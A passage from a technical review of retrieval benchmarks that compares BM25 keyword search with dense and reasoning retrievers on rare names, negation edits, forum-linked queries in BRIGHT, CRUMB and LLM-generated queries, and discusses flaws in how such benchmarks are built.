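Further training showed that unfamiliar names were only part of the problem. The researchers trained DPR on up to 8,000 birthplace facts that shared no tokens with the facts in the test. Its accuracy on birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%. Training on a different wording, "What is the birthplace of [E]?", worked just as well. So DPR could handle new names once it had learned that kind of question. However, after this training its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%.

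Most of the improvement came from retraining the passage encoder. Retraining it alone gave 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for retraining only the question encoder. This fix takes a lot of compute, because a new passage encoder means recomputing every vector in the corpus.

Hofstätter and colleagues found no such weakness on MS MARCO. They grouped the queries by the frequency of their rarest word, and the dense retriever TAS-B beat BM25 even on queries with very rare words. But TAS-B had been trained on MS MARCO, so its training covered the type of query it was tested on, as DPR's extra training did. The two results suggest that rare names cause the most trouble when the type of question is also new to the retriever.

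Dense retrievers can also learn to match exact words if training encourages it. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) combined DPR with a second dense model trained to imitate keyword search. The combination reached 73.6% on EntityQuestions, compared with 70.8% for BM25 and 56.6% for DPR alone (averaged over questions instead of relations).

### Newer retrievers on rare names

BM25's lead has since shrunk to a few points and is mostly confined to the rarest names. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, tested newer embedding models on EntityQuestions and on PopQA, a similar dataset. They call an entity long-tail if its frequency is between 10 and 100, infrequent up to 10,000, and frequent above that. These are the top-20 accuracies:

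| Retriever | EntityQuestions, long-tail | EntityQuestions, infrequent | EntityQuestions, frequent | PopQA, long-tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 69.2 | 66.8 |
| BGE | 60.3 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 61.2 |
| Gemma | 61.1 | 71.5 | 82.7 | 61.7 |
| NV-Embed | 61.6 | 70.7 | 84.3 | 62.3 |
| RPDR | 68.1 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 75.7 |

BGE, Gemma and NV-Embed are general-purpose models from 2024. On the long-tail names in EntityQuestions, NV-Embed is only 1.9 points behind BM25, and the two tie when only the first ten passages are counted. On PopQA, NV-Embed is still 4.5 points behind.

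RPDR is the researchers' own retriever. They generated questions about little-known entities, turned each into a vector, and had a second model try to reconstruct the question from the vector. They trained the older retriever Contriever on the questions the second model reconstructed correctly, since it can't recover a name that the vector doesn't encode. For EntityQuestions they added the dataset's own 176,600 training questions, an advantage the other models may not have had. PopQA has no training set, so RPDR's 8.9-point lead over BM25 there is better evidence than its results on EntityQuestions. RPDR learned to tell John X from John XIX but still struggled with unusual spellings such as "Ern Noskó".

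*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) found that embedding models missed some passages that contained the query's exact words. BM25 did better than the embedding models on queries about entities and worse on abstract queries.

### Edits that reverse a claim

A document can keep its topic, its names and nearly all its wording and still state the opposite. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, made about 63,000 such documents for a benchmark called CoverageBench-Negate. It extends CoverageBench, which measures how many of the claims needed for a complete answer a retriever's results support. These small claims are called nuggets. The edits take four steps:

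1. Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, writes a claim that contradicts a nugget but keeps its entities and context.
2. In a document that supports the nugget, the model finds the words that do so.
3. It rewrites only those words, so that the document supports the opposite claim.
4. Automatic checks reject edits that still support the original claim, fail to support the new one or change the surrounding context.

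For example, the model changed a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that it "often remains elevated". The queries stay the same, but the corpus now contains both the original and the edited documents, and the retriever's top 20 results should cover both the original and the opposite claims.

The main metric is α-nDCG@20, a form of nDCG that here halves the credit for a nugget each time another document repeats it. Subtopic recall is the share of nuggets that the top 20 results cover. The table compares scores before and after adding the edited documents to the corpus.

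| Change in score | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Jina v5 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-nDCG@20 on RAG 2024 | −0.13 | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| Subtopic recall on RAG 2024 | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| α-nDCG@20, average relative change on six datasets | −16.8% | −22.3% | −24.5% |
| Subtopic recall, average relative change on six datasets | −21.4% | −22.9% | −23.6% |

BM25's advantage on RAG 2024 depends on the metric. All three retrievers lost about the same share of the nuggets, but the dense ones lost more on the metric that also accounts for order and repetition.

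To explain the difference, Abrishamchian and colleagues compared the scores of each original and its edited copy. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs, Qwen3 in 58% and Jina in 56%. They conclude that BM25 is much better at telling originals from edited copies.

But BM25 can't detect that an edit reverses a claim, because its score for a document can change only if the edit alters the document's length or the number of times a query word occurs. Ranking the original higher isn't correct either, because the query asks about the whole topic and both claims are relevant. The dense retrievers' larger drop may come from near-copies filling the results. A document that supports several nuggets can yield several edited copies, and a retriever that gives them all similar scores will tend to rank them together.

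The labels are uncertain too. Two people checked 120 pairs. One judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of them, and the other judged this in 58%.

NevIR, an older test of negation, avoids the problem of the single query by pairing two nearly identical documents with a query for each. A retriever must reverse its ranking of the documents when the query changes. One that ignores the negation prefers the same document both times, so it gets 50% of the queries right but none of the pairs of queries, while guessing gets 25% of the pairs right. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) found that language models that rerank a whole list did best, though still worse than people.

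Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, used NevIR to test a search system that combines dense, learned keyword and BM25 scores. The system ranked the right passage higher for 52.3% of queries but got only 10.8% of the pairs right. Reranking its top 20 results with Qwen3-14B, and using the original scores to break ties, raised these figures to 77.5% and 59.0%. Adding BM25 to a dense retriever therefore doesn't solve the problem of negation, but reranking with a model that processes the query and document together helps a great deal.

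A ranker can also do well on a pair test but rank passages badly overall. Bian and colleagues trained one ranker only on pairs, and it preferred the right passage for 56.6% of queries, more than the original system did. But the average rank of the right passage worsened from 4 to 92.

Sometimes the word that matters names something the retriever should exclude. For the ExcluIR dataset's query "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?", a page only about tulips is wrong, even though "tulips" may well be the query's rarest word. Van den Elsen and colleagues found that training on either NevIR or ExcluIR did not reliably improve results on the other, so a test of negation needs both kinds of example.

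Some numbers, such as "K-310", have to match exactly, while others have to be compared. A £45 tap is a correct result for "taps under £50" even though the numbers differ. BM25 cannot compare the two prices, and *NumColBERT* (2026) cites an analysis that found dense retrievers are also weak at such comparisons.

### Keyword search in a growing corpus

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, tested retrieval on a fictional company's documents, including emails, tickets and meeting transcripts. They used the same 500 questions on 28 corpora, each containing the one before it, which grow from 1,144 documents to 511,959. The smallest corpus includes all the gold documents and 326 "traps", which are on the right topic but factually wrong. The same language model wrote the answers for every system. Each answer's score is the percentage of required facts it contains, or zero if it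 is wrong overall.

| Documents | BM25 | Dense retriever | Agent that browses files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

The dense retriever was Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which is much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter version in CoverageBench-Negate's experiments. BM25's lead over it may therefore not hold against the best dense retrievers.

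In Wang and colleagues' dataset, a language model kept a document as a trap if it covered the same topic as a gold document but had the wrong version, date or decision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "exact matching is therefore advantaged", because the questions contain precise terms and the traps resemble the gold documents in meaning. If a question names version 3.2 and the trap describes version 3.1, BM25 can match the exact term, while a dense retriever may give the trap and the gold document nearly the same score.

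The way the researchers found the traps should have the opposite effect. Candidates came either from BM25's top ten or from a dense model that reordered BM25's top 200 (or top 1,000 for questions without an answer), so every trap was a document that BM25 already ranked fairly high. Documents that would mislead only the dense retriever could not be included. When the researchers later let the dense model search the whole corpus for 90 of the questions, it found 115 traps, and its results included only 57 of the 431 traps and similar distractors confirmed earlier.

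The choice of traps also cannot explain the result on the full corpus. The traps are ordinary documents from that corpus, so it would contain the same documents whichever ones the researchers had picked. BM25 led the dense retriever by 20.6 points on the full corpus, compared with 16.6 on the smallest.

If the benchmark favours keyword search, the questions are the more likely reason. Its makers generated some of them from the documents, which tends to make questions repeat the documents' wording. *A RAG-Based Institutional Assistant* (2025) describes the same problem in a Portuguese dataset, where paraphrasing the questions cut BM25's top-1 accuracy from 0.31 to 0.15 in one setting and lowered the accuracy of embedding models less.

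Wang and colleagues therefore reworded about 150 questions and tested them on two small corpora. BM25 still led the dense retriever, by 63.9 to 51.8 with 1,144 documents and by 60.1 to 49.9 with 2,254, so copied phrasing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a paraphrase usually keeps project names, dates and version numbers, the terms that help BM25 most. That advantage is fair if employees use those terms when they search, but not if the questions contain names that a real employee wouldn't know. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the reworded questions on the larger corpora.

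Exact matching also worked well as a first step for a language model agent. On 150 questions and the full corpus, the agent scored 69.4 when it searched with BM25 and 36.9 when it browsed files. BM25 alone scored 54.8.

### Including both kinds of case

A fair test needs distractors that repeat words from the query without answering it, because otherwise a retriever that only counts shared words can score too high. It also needs items in which an exact word decides relevance, because otherwise a retriever that fails to distinguish between different names or numbers can score too high.

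For the second kind, a tester can change one name or code in a document to another that occurs in the corpus, then write a query for each version, as NevIR does for negation. The query "washer for tap K-310" would be paired with "washer for tap K-301", and each document would be relevant to only one of them. A retriever that favors the shorter document or the more familiar name regardless of the query can then rank the documents correctly for only one of the two queries. The tester should report results for each kind of item separately.

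The LIMIT dataset shows how much a comparison of retrievers can depend on whether the queries share words with the relevant documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) built it for *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, writing 50,000 short documents about what invented people like and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with two relevant documents. BM25 was nearly perfect, while the embedding models struggled to reach a Recall@100 of 20%. The researchers then replaced the things people like with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", in a version with 46 documents. BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%, which put BM25 below most of the embedding models.

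Weller and colleagues blame the embedding models' failure on the size of their vectors. They prove that if every set of k documents out of n must be retrievable, and must outscore the rest by at least 2γ, the vectors need a minimum number of dimensions d:

$$d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

For 46 documents, two per query and a γ of 0.1, the minimum is 3 dimensions. When the researchers optimised the vectors directly for the test, 12 were enough. The real models have up to 4,096 and still failed, so vector size alone can't explain their scores on the small version.

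An existing dataset may already contain both kinds of case, but the overlap coefficient doesn't separate them well because it counts all words equally. The K-310 document contains three of the four words in "washer for tap K-310" and the K-301 document contains two, a small difference for the word that decides everything. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, use a better measure, the IDF of the rarest word that the query q shares with its gold document g:

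$$\tau(q)=\max_{t\in q\cap g}\text{IDF}(t)$$

If "K-310" occurs in three of a million documents, τ, the IDF of the rarest shared word, is 12.6. Without that match, the rarest shared word might be "washer", which has an IDF of 6.2 if it occurs in 2,000 documents. Exact matching could help with queries that have a high τ, but the tester still has to check whether a distractor contains the same rare word.

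Xue and colleagues applied the measure to code search, where the task is to find the file that a programmer has to change. The dense retriever's advantage over BM25 came mainly from queries that lacked the code's rare words. When a language model added likely function and file names to the queries, BM25's nDCG@10 on one set rose from 0.498 to 0.613, above the dense retriever's 0.532 on the original queries. (The language model may have known some of the code from its training.)

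Their study also shows that a poor setup can make exact matching look weaker than it is. Short chunks suit dense models, and when both systems searched files cut into short chunks, the dense retriever led BM25 by 0.121 on the same set. The lead fell to 0.034 when BM25 searched whole files.

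## Collecting real questions whose answers use different words

Testers can also collect questions that people really asked and whose useful documents happen to be worded differently, rather than write or edit most of the test material themselves as in the last two sections. Search logs are a poor source because they record clicks only on pages that a search engine already found. Forums are better because people who answer a question often link to a page that supports their answer, and they may know the technical term that the asker lacked. The link can then lead to a page that a search with the asker's words would miss.

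Su, Yen and colleagues built *BRIGHT*, a benchmark of 1,384 queries, largely on this idea and posted the first results in July 2024. Of these queries, 749 come from seven sites on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and cover subjects from biology to robotics. The rest are coding and mathematics problems.

### From a link to a label

The StackExchange part took four steps:

1. Annotators chose posts with an accepted or well-rated answer that links to web pages.
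2. They followed the links and kept the pages that the answer depends on. Passages from these pages became the gold documents.
3. They searched Google with the post's title, or with keywords from a language model, for pages on the same topic that don't meet the asker's need. Passages from these became distractors.
4. Three annotators had to agree unanimously on the labels.

One post asks, "Does the genetic sequence of SARS-CoV-2 end with 33 A's?" Many RNA viruses have such a run of A's, called a poly(A) tail. Suppose an answer explains this and links to a page on polyadenylation, the process that adds these tails. The gold passages would come from that page, even though it may never mention the virus or the number 33. A Google search for the post's title would return pages about sequencing the SARS-CoV-2 genome. These would make good distractors because they repeat "genetic sequence" and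 "SARS-CoV-2" without explaining the A's.

Distractors found this way will tend to share words with the question, while the linked pages were not chosen for their wording. A retriever still can't do well just by avoiding shared words, because each site's corpus also contains the pages collected for its other questions. The procedure doesn't guarantee low word overlap, so testers still have to measure it. BM25 scores 27.2 on earth science and 12.5 on psychology (all scores in this section are multiplied by 100 and are nDCG@10 unless stated otherwise).

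### Relevance in the coding and theorem parts

The other parts of BRIGHT don't use links, and "relevant" means something different in each.

| Part | Queries | The query is | A document is relevant if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 749 | A forum post | Supports an answer to the post |
| LeetCode | 142 | A programming problem | Is a similar problem with its solution |
| Pony | 112 | A task in Pony, a little-used programming language | Documents the syntax that the task needs |
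| AoPS | 111 | A competition maths problem | Is a solved problem that uses the same theorem |
| TheoremQA, questions | 194 | A maths problem | Is a solved problem that uses the same theorem |
| TheoremQA, theorems | 76 | A maths problem | States a theorem that helps to solve it |

Two problems that need the same theorem can describe unrelated situations. One theorem query describes an imaginary digital scale that weighs infinitely many tiny dots, which gives a word matcher few useful words to match. But someone trying to solve that problem might not consider another solved problem an answer to their search.

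A system that judges usefulness in the ordinary way can therefore lose points. In *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2026) used the language model gpt-oss-120b to rerank the results of Reason-Embed-4B, a dense retriever trained for queries that need reasoning. The average over BRIGHT's 12 tasks rose from 36.9 to 40.3, but the score on LeetCode fell from 37.1 to 25.3. On AoPS, neither system scored above 13. The 12-task average mixes several abilities, and only the StackExchange part directly tests whether a retriever can find the page that answers a question.

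### The original results

In 2024 the dense retriever SFR-Embedding-Mistral led the MTEB leaderboard with 59.0 on its retrieval tasks. On BRIGHT it scored 18.3. (The 2025 conference version of *BRIGHT* has 1,398 queries and gives the score as 18.0.)

The drop is large, but it doesn't show that the model had been relying on shared words. A model that didn't know enough biology to connect a run of A's with polyadenylation would also score lower. Keyword search did badly too, with ordinary BM25 averaging 42.5 on BEIR and 13.7 on BRIGHT in tests by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues.

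Su and colleagues also had language models write out their reasoning about each question, then searched with that text instead of the question. They reported gains of up to 12.2 points. On the benchmark's leaderboard, BM25 scores 14.5 with the original questions and 27.0 with GPT-4's reasoning. In 2024, the best retriever using the original questions scored 22.5.

For the question about the 33 A's, GPT-4's reasoning would probably include the words "poly(A) tail", which BM25 can match. The retriever then only has to match terms, because the language model has already connected the question's wording to the answer's. So a score with rewritten queries measures both the language model's knowledge and the retriever's ability to search.

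### Scores at the end of 2026

In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (April 2026), Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues ran 14 retrievers on BRIGHT with the original questions. The average scores matched the published ones for all eight models that Su and colleagues had also tested. BM25 scored 14.5 again, and Diver-Retriever, a 4-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning, did best with 29.4. Preparing the corpora took under four minutes for BM25 and about six hours for Diver-Retriever, which encoded one document at a time.

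The BM25 in this comparison isn't quite the standard formula. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues discovered that Su and colleagues' software weights the words of the query as if the query were a document too:

$$\text{score}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q\cap D}\text{IDF}(t)^2\cdot s(t,D)\cdot s(t,Q)$$

Here s is the fraction from the BM25 formula, calculated once for the document and once for the query. Squaring the IDF gives rare words much more weight. A word with an IDF of 12 counts 144 times as much as a word with an IDF of 1, instead of 12 times as much. This helps when the queries are long forum posts full of incidental words, and the variant gains about a point on BRIGHT. On BEIR, where queries are shorter, it loses 1.6 points. Comparing a new retriever with ordinary BM25 on BRIGHT therefore slightly overstates the retriever's lead.

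Several systems have since outperformed Diver-Retriever, but they do different amounts of work per query. *Learning When to Think* (October 2026) introduced AURA, a retriever that can write out its reasoning before it searches. *LLM-guided Hierarchical Search for End-to-end Reasoning Intensive Retrieval* (Gupta, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LATTICE, which doesn't use vector search. It arranges the corpus into a tree of topics with written summaries, and a language model searches down the tree for promising documents. A version called LATTICE++ merges these results with those of BM25 and a dense retriever.

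| System | Work done besides a single search | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | None | 14.5 |
| Diver-Retriever-4B | None | 29.4 |
| Reason-Embed-4B | None | 36.9 |
| AURA | The retriever writes its own reasoning | 34.7 |
| Diver-Retriever-4B | GPT-4 expands the query | 32.1 |
| Reason-Embed-4B | gpt-oss-120b reranks the top 100 | 40.3 |
| DIVER v3 | An ensemble of trained components | 46.8 |
| LATTICE | A language model searches a topic tree | 46.7 |
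| LATTICE++ | The same, merged with two other searches | 49.1 |

The best retriever on its own scores 36.9 here, and the best pipeline scores 49.1. The higher score comes with slower responses, and Gupta and colleagues recommend LATTICE only where a delay of tens of seconds per query is acceptable.

Neither figure is certain to be the record. INF-X-Retriever rewrites a long question as a short search query and then runs one dense search, according to its project page, *INF-X-Retriever*. The model card *inf retriever v1 pro* reports that INF-X-Retriever held first place on BRIGHT on 17 December 2025. Its retriever scores only 26.3 with the original questions, so most of that success must come from the rewriting.

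Small differences in scores between papers mean little. The strongest baseline without written reasoning in *Learning When to Think* scored 28.9, so the comparison can't have included Reason-Embed-4B, which scored 36.9. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) warns that its list of published scores combines different test procedures. For example, it lists the retriever RaDeR at 34.6 on biology, but Abdallah and colleagues measured 23.4, perhaps with a different version of the model.

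BRIGHT also has no separate development set, so people may end up tuning a system's settings on the test questions. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) notes that the makers of an earlier model had tuned the maximum query length separately for each part of BRIGHT. It therefore used fixed settings to retest the public models in its comparison.

### Relabelling the linked pages

One good link is enough to answer a forum post, so the person answering has no reason to link to every useful page, and later readers may not add more. The other useful pages may be missing from the corpus, or present but unlabeled. Even on a linked page, only one paragraph may support the answer, so the other passages may not help.

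Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, found that BRIGHT's gold passages usually came from only one or two web pages per question, and that many had little to do with the question. In May 2026 they released BRIGHT-PRO, a relabelled version of BRIGHT's StackExchange part with 739 queries.

Experts in each field divided each question into reasoning aspects, the separate points that a sound answer needs, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. They then reviewed BRIGHT's gold passages, discarded those without explicit evidence for any aspect, and merged neighbouring passages that supported the same one. Finally, they searched the web for more evidence, sometimes with AI search tools. A second expert checked every question. The average number of gold passages per question rose from 5.4 to 7.1, and in biology it more than doubled, from 3.6 to 7.8.

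The aspects also allow a different kind of score. Weighted aspect recall adds up the weights of the aspects that the first k results cover:

$$\text{A-Recall@}k=\sum_{a}w_a\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the top }k\text{ results include evidence for aspect }a]$$

Suppose the question about the 33 A's has three aspects: what the run of A's is (rated 5), what it does for the virus (rated 3), and why its length varies (rated 2). Scaling the ratings to add up to 1 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A retriever that returns three gold passages about what the run is gets 0.5, while one that returns a gold passage for each aspect gets 1. BRIGHT-PRO's main metric, α-nDCG@25, also gives less credit for repeated coverage of an aspect.

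| Retriever | BRIGHT, nDCG@10 | BRIGHT-PRO, α-nDCG@25 |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | 33.8 | 68.0 |
| Diver-Retriever-4B | 28.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 23.7 | 49.5 |
| Instructor-XL | 18.9 | 46.3 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 24.4 | 41.0 |
| BM25 | 14.5 | 40.3 |

The two columns use different metrics, so only the systems' rankings can be compared. The top systems rank the same in both, but ReasonIR-8B falls from sixth of 13 to eleventh. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to its training, which paired each query with a single relevant passage.

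Part of the fall comes from the change in tasks, since the BRIGHT column averages all 12 while BRIGHT-PRO keeps only the seven from StackExchange. In Abdallah and colleagues' scores, ReasonIR leads Instructor-XL by 5.2 points over all 12 tasks but by only 0.4 over those seven. Dropping the coding and theorem tasks therefore removes nearly all of its lead, even with the original labels. The new labels and metric must explain the rest of the fall, including why ReasonIR now scores so close to BM25, which it beat by 6.7 points on the old StackExchange labels.

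Zhao and colleagues also gave ten of the retrievers to an agent based on GPT-5-mini, which wrote its own searches for 175 of the questions. BM25 did about as well as Qwen3-Embedding-8B at finding evidence, scoring 51.5 against 51.8 after three rounds of searching. The researchers credit the agent's follow-up searches, which contain concrete keywords. But BM25 already matched Qwen3-Embedding-8B in the first round (44.5 against 44.1), so the agent's opening search must have helped too.

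Duplicate passages affect scores less than the missing pages might suggest. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that up to 38% of the passages in a BRIGHT task are exact copies of others, and that up to 36.5% have fewer than five tokens. Most of the copies are scraps that aren't relevant to any question. Giving every copy of a gold passage the same label raised Reason-Embed-4B's average over the StackExchange tasks from 42.4 to 42.8. The largest change for any retriever on one task was 1.4 points, and the stronger retrievers gained most because they had found more of the unlabelled copies.

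### Borrowing complex tasks from other datasets

Forum links produce one kind of hard query. In *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*, Julian Killingback and Hamed Zamani introduced CRUMB, the Complex Retrieval Unified Multi-task Benchmark, which takes eight kinds of complex query from existing datasets. They call a query complex if it has several parts or requirements, so a complex query can still be easy or share many words with its answer.

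| Task | Query | Documents | BM25 | Best of eight neural retrievers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of the tongue | A half-remembered film | Wikipedia pages | 1.1 | 30.5 |
| Theorems | A maths problem | Theorems | 2.1 | 37.4 |
| Code | A programming problem | Solutions in code | 4.1 | 39.5 |
| Legal | A housing question about one US state | Statutes | 6.4 | 42.8 |
| StackExchange | A forum post | Web pages | 8.8 | 32.7 |
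| Set operations | Conditions joined by "and", "or" or "not" | Wikipedia pages | 19.7 | 23.1 |
| Clinical trials | A patient's history | Trial descriptions | 22.4 | 46.8 |
| Papers | A paragraph describing a research need | Abstracts | 37.6 | 45.7 |

The labels come from a different source in each task. In the tip-of-the-tongue task, the gold document is the film the person had in mind. For code, it is a reference solution, which often shares hardly any words with the problem because programmers in a hurry use short variable names and few comments. People rated the pages for the set-operation queries, and GPT-3.5 judged the papers.

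Killingback and Zamani also filtered the datasets they collected. For the set operations, they kept only queries about books and films, since only those had human relevance judgments, and dropped any that raters found unnatural. They took the StackExchange and theorem tasks from BRIGHT but rebuilt the StackExchange task. They thought BRIGHT's corpora were too small, with 500 to 2,000 source pages per subject, and that careless splitting had left passages containing only menus and other boilerplate. They downloaded the pages again, put all seven subjects into one corpus, and added each passage's headings to its text. They kept a query only if each of its gold passages fitted inside a single new passage, which left 107 test queries. They also set aside development queries for every task.

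The BM25 column shows on which tasks word matching helps little. On the film task, BM25 places the right film in its first 1,000 results for only 14.1% of queries, so a reranker using those results could not recover the film for the other 85.9%. GTE-Qwen2-7B, which has the highest average over the eight tasks at 34.6, finds it for 86.7% but seldom ranks it near the top, scoring only 25.3 on nDCG@10. The set-operation queries, by contrast, name their subjects, so BM25 comes within 3.4 points of the best neural retriever. Their difficulty is in combining the conditions.

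Rewriting the queries with Gemma-3 27B, a language model, helped the weaker retrievers on CRUMB but lowered the strongest retriever's average on every metric. Abdallah and colleagues likewise found smaller gains for strong retrievers on BRIGHT, and some losses on mathematics and code. The large gain that GPT-4's reasoning gave BM25 in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to how rewriting will affect a current dense retriever.

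### Unusual askers and public answers

Forum posts aren't typical searches. The biology posts in BRIGHT average 115 tokens and the robotics posts 819, compared with six words for an MS MARCO query. A person typing the same question into a search box would leave out most of the background. Many people also turn to a forum only after searching has failed, so the posts probably over-represent questions that search engines handle badly. They are therefore useful for finding failures but poor for estimating how often failures happen. Links also seldom label documents by tone or intent, the subject of a newer benchmark, OBLIQ-Bench.

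The posts are also public, and language models train on large amounts of public text. Killingback and Zamani list Stack Exchange among the training data of Snowflake Arctic Embed, one of the retrievers they tested. If a thread is in a model's training data, the question, the answer and the link may appear there together.

Su and colleagues tested for leakage by including documents from the benchmark in a model's training data. Its scores stayed about the same, so they concluded that BRIGHT is robust to leakage from pretraining. This is reassuring about models trained only on the web pages, many of which are on Wikipedia and hard to keep out of training data. It is weaker evidence about models trained on the threads, because the threads also show which question each page answers.

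The risk is probably greatest for pipelines. If GPT-4 has memorized the thread about the 33 A's, its "reasoning" can repeat the term from the accepted answer, and then even BM25 will find the linked page. A tester could check for this by using the same method to collect threads posted after the language model's training data ends, then comparing the gain from rewriting on old and new threads. If the gain is much smaller on new threads that are otherwise similar, part of the gain on the old ones came from memorized answers.

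## Generating hard queries with language models

A language model can write queries for any corpus, while forum threads cover only what people discuss there. It is also cheap, and the 55,352 queries in *FormBench* cost $904.41, or about 1.6 cents each. But when a model writes a query from a passage, it tends to reuse the passage's words.

In FormBench, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote questions about passages from US patents on paints, medicines, lubricants and other mixtures. It was instructed to avoid direct quotes, but in one question it asked which "hydrophobic compounds are entrapped in wax seeded latex polymers" to make paint resist scuffing. The passage contains "hydrophobic compounds", "entrapped" and "wax seeded latex".

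A model can put the documents' vocabulary into a query even without seeing the documents. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, gave eight models descriptions of 100 search situations for which people had already written queries. In one situation, a friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but one model's query included "NHS guidance" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms the searcher would probably learn only from the results.

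The researchers flagged a concept if it was prominent in the relevant documents but absent from the description and from every person's query. Flagged concepts made up 7.4% of the non-generic concepts in the models' queries and appeared in 97 of the 100 situations. Two of the five prompts deliberately included material from the documents, and people who checked a sample agreed with about 68% of the flags. The problem occurred with every prompt, including one that told the model to avoid unsupported concepts. Selecting among the finished queries removed 99% of the detected cases, so filtering is more reliable than instructing the model.

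Giving the model good examples also improves its queries. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026), judges preferred human-written queries to fully generated ones, which were too specific and too formal. When the model received similar human queries as examples, most comparisons between its queries and human ones ended in a tie.

### Near-zero scores on FormBench

FormBench builds each query from three passages in different patents. One is the gold passage. The other two are distractors, chosen by how many ingredients, processes and uses they have in common with it. If E₁ and E₂ are the sets of such items in two passages, their similarity is:

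$$J=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

The closer distractor has a J of 0.30 to 0.50 and the other has a J of 0.05 to 0.15. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a question that only the gold passage answers. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checks that the question is grammatical and realistic, then has to pick the gold passage from the three, which are shown in shuffled order. About 72% of the questions pass.

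Retrievers answer the same queries on two corpora, C0 and C1, which each hold about a million passages, including the gold passages. The rest of C0 is patent passages chosen at random. The rest of C1 comes from the same chemical fields as the gold passages and includes the other passages from their patents.

| Retriever | nDCG@10 on C0 | nDCG@10 on C1 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.467 | 0.375 | 80% |
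| Nomic | 0.166 | 0.148 | 89% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.265 | 0.232 | 87% |
| The same, trained further on FormBench | 0.484 | 0.409 | 84% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.213 | 0.009 | 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.199 | 0.008 | 4% |
| Voyage-4-large | 0.183 | 0.006 | 3% |
| Voyage-3.5 | 0.053 | 0.003 | 5% |

The researchers attribute the near-zero scores to the commercial models giving almost the same similarity to every passage in a field. For OpenAI's larger model, the similarity of the first and hundredth results differed by 0.096 on average, compared with 0.177 to 0.206 for the models trained further on FormBench.

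This explanation is weak because a ranking depends only on the order of the similarities, so halving every difference between them would leave the ranking unchanged. It would also be odd if harder distractors lowered the scores of four models from two companies by nearly the same amount, 95% to 97%, but lowered the score of a small open model like Nomic by only 11%.

A technical fault in the C1 index, such as vectors stored under the wrong passage's identifier, could produce the same pattern. Two of the five published examples are consistent with such a fault. For a question about engine coolant, the top result from OpenAI's larger model was a passage about oilfield brine, from the patent numbered immediately after the correct one. For the paint question, the model's top result came from a patent nine numbers after the correct one. These examples are only weak evidence, because neighbouring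 patents can belong to the same subject class, as the coolant and brine patents do.

The scoring software seems sound, since it gave OpenAI's model 0.780 on another chemistry benchmark, close to the published 0.775. But that result doesn't test the C1 index. A simple check would be to search C1 with the text of each gold passage, which should return that passage first. Without such a check, the near-zero scores are poor evidence that commercial models can't tell similar formulations apart.

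### Filtering out shared wording

Kuehlkamp and colleagues tried to remove copied wording from their generated queries about 200 Wikipedia articles. Their procedure has six steps:

1. A program picks the gold text, which is one passage, two passages from different sections, or a whole section. The model doesn't choose it, so it can't misreport which text the query is about.
2. Gemma 4, a language model with 26 billion parameters, writes a query for that text. Some queries may refer to their subject only vaguely, for example as "the commander".
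3. A filter rejects the query if it has four consecutive words in common with the gold text, or if its ROUGE-L score against that text is above 0.35.
4. The model paraphrases the query.
5. The paraphrase goes through the same filter.
6. BM25 searches with the final queries, and the researchers count how often it ranks the gold text first.

Of 2,306 generated queries, 1,945 survived the filtering, and the researchers kept 951 to balance the types.

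ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the query q words and the gold text g words, the score is:

$$F_1=\frac{2L}{q+g}$$

For the query "how do I fix a leaking tap" and the text "To fix a leaking tap, close the valve and replace the washer", the longest shared sequence is "fix a leaking tap". The score is therefore 2 × 4 / (7 + 12), or 0.42. The filter rejects the query, and the four-word rule would have rejected it too.

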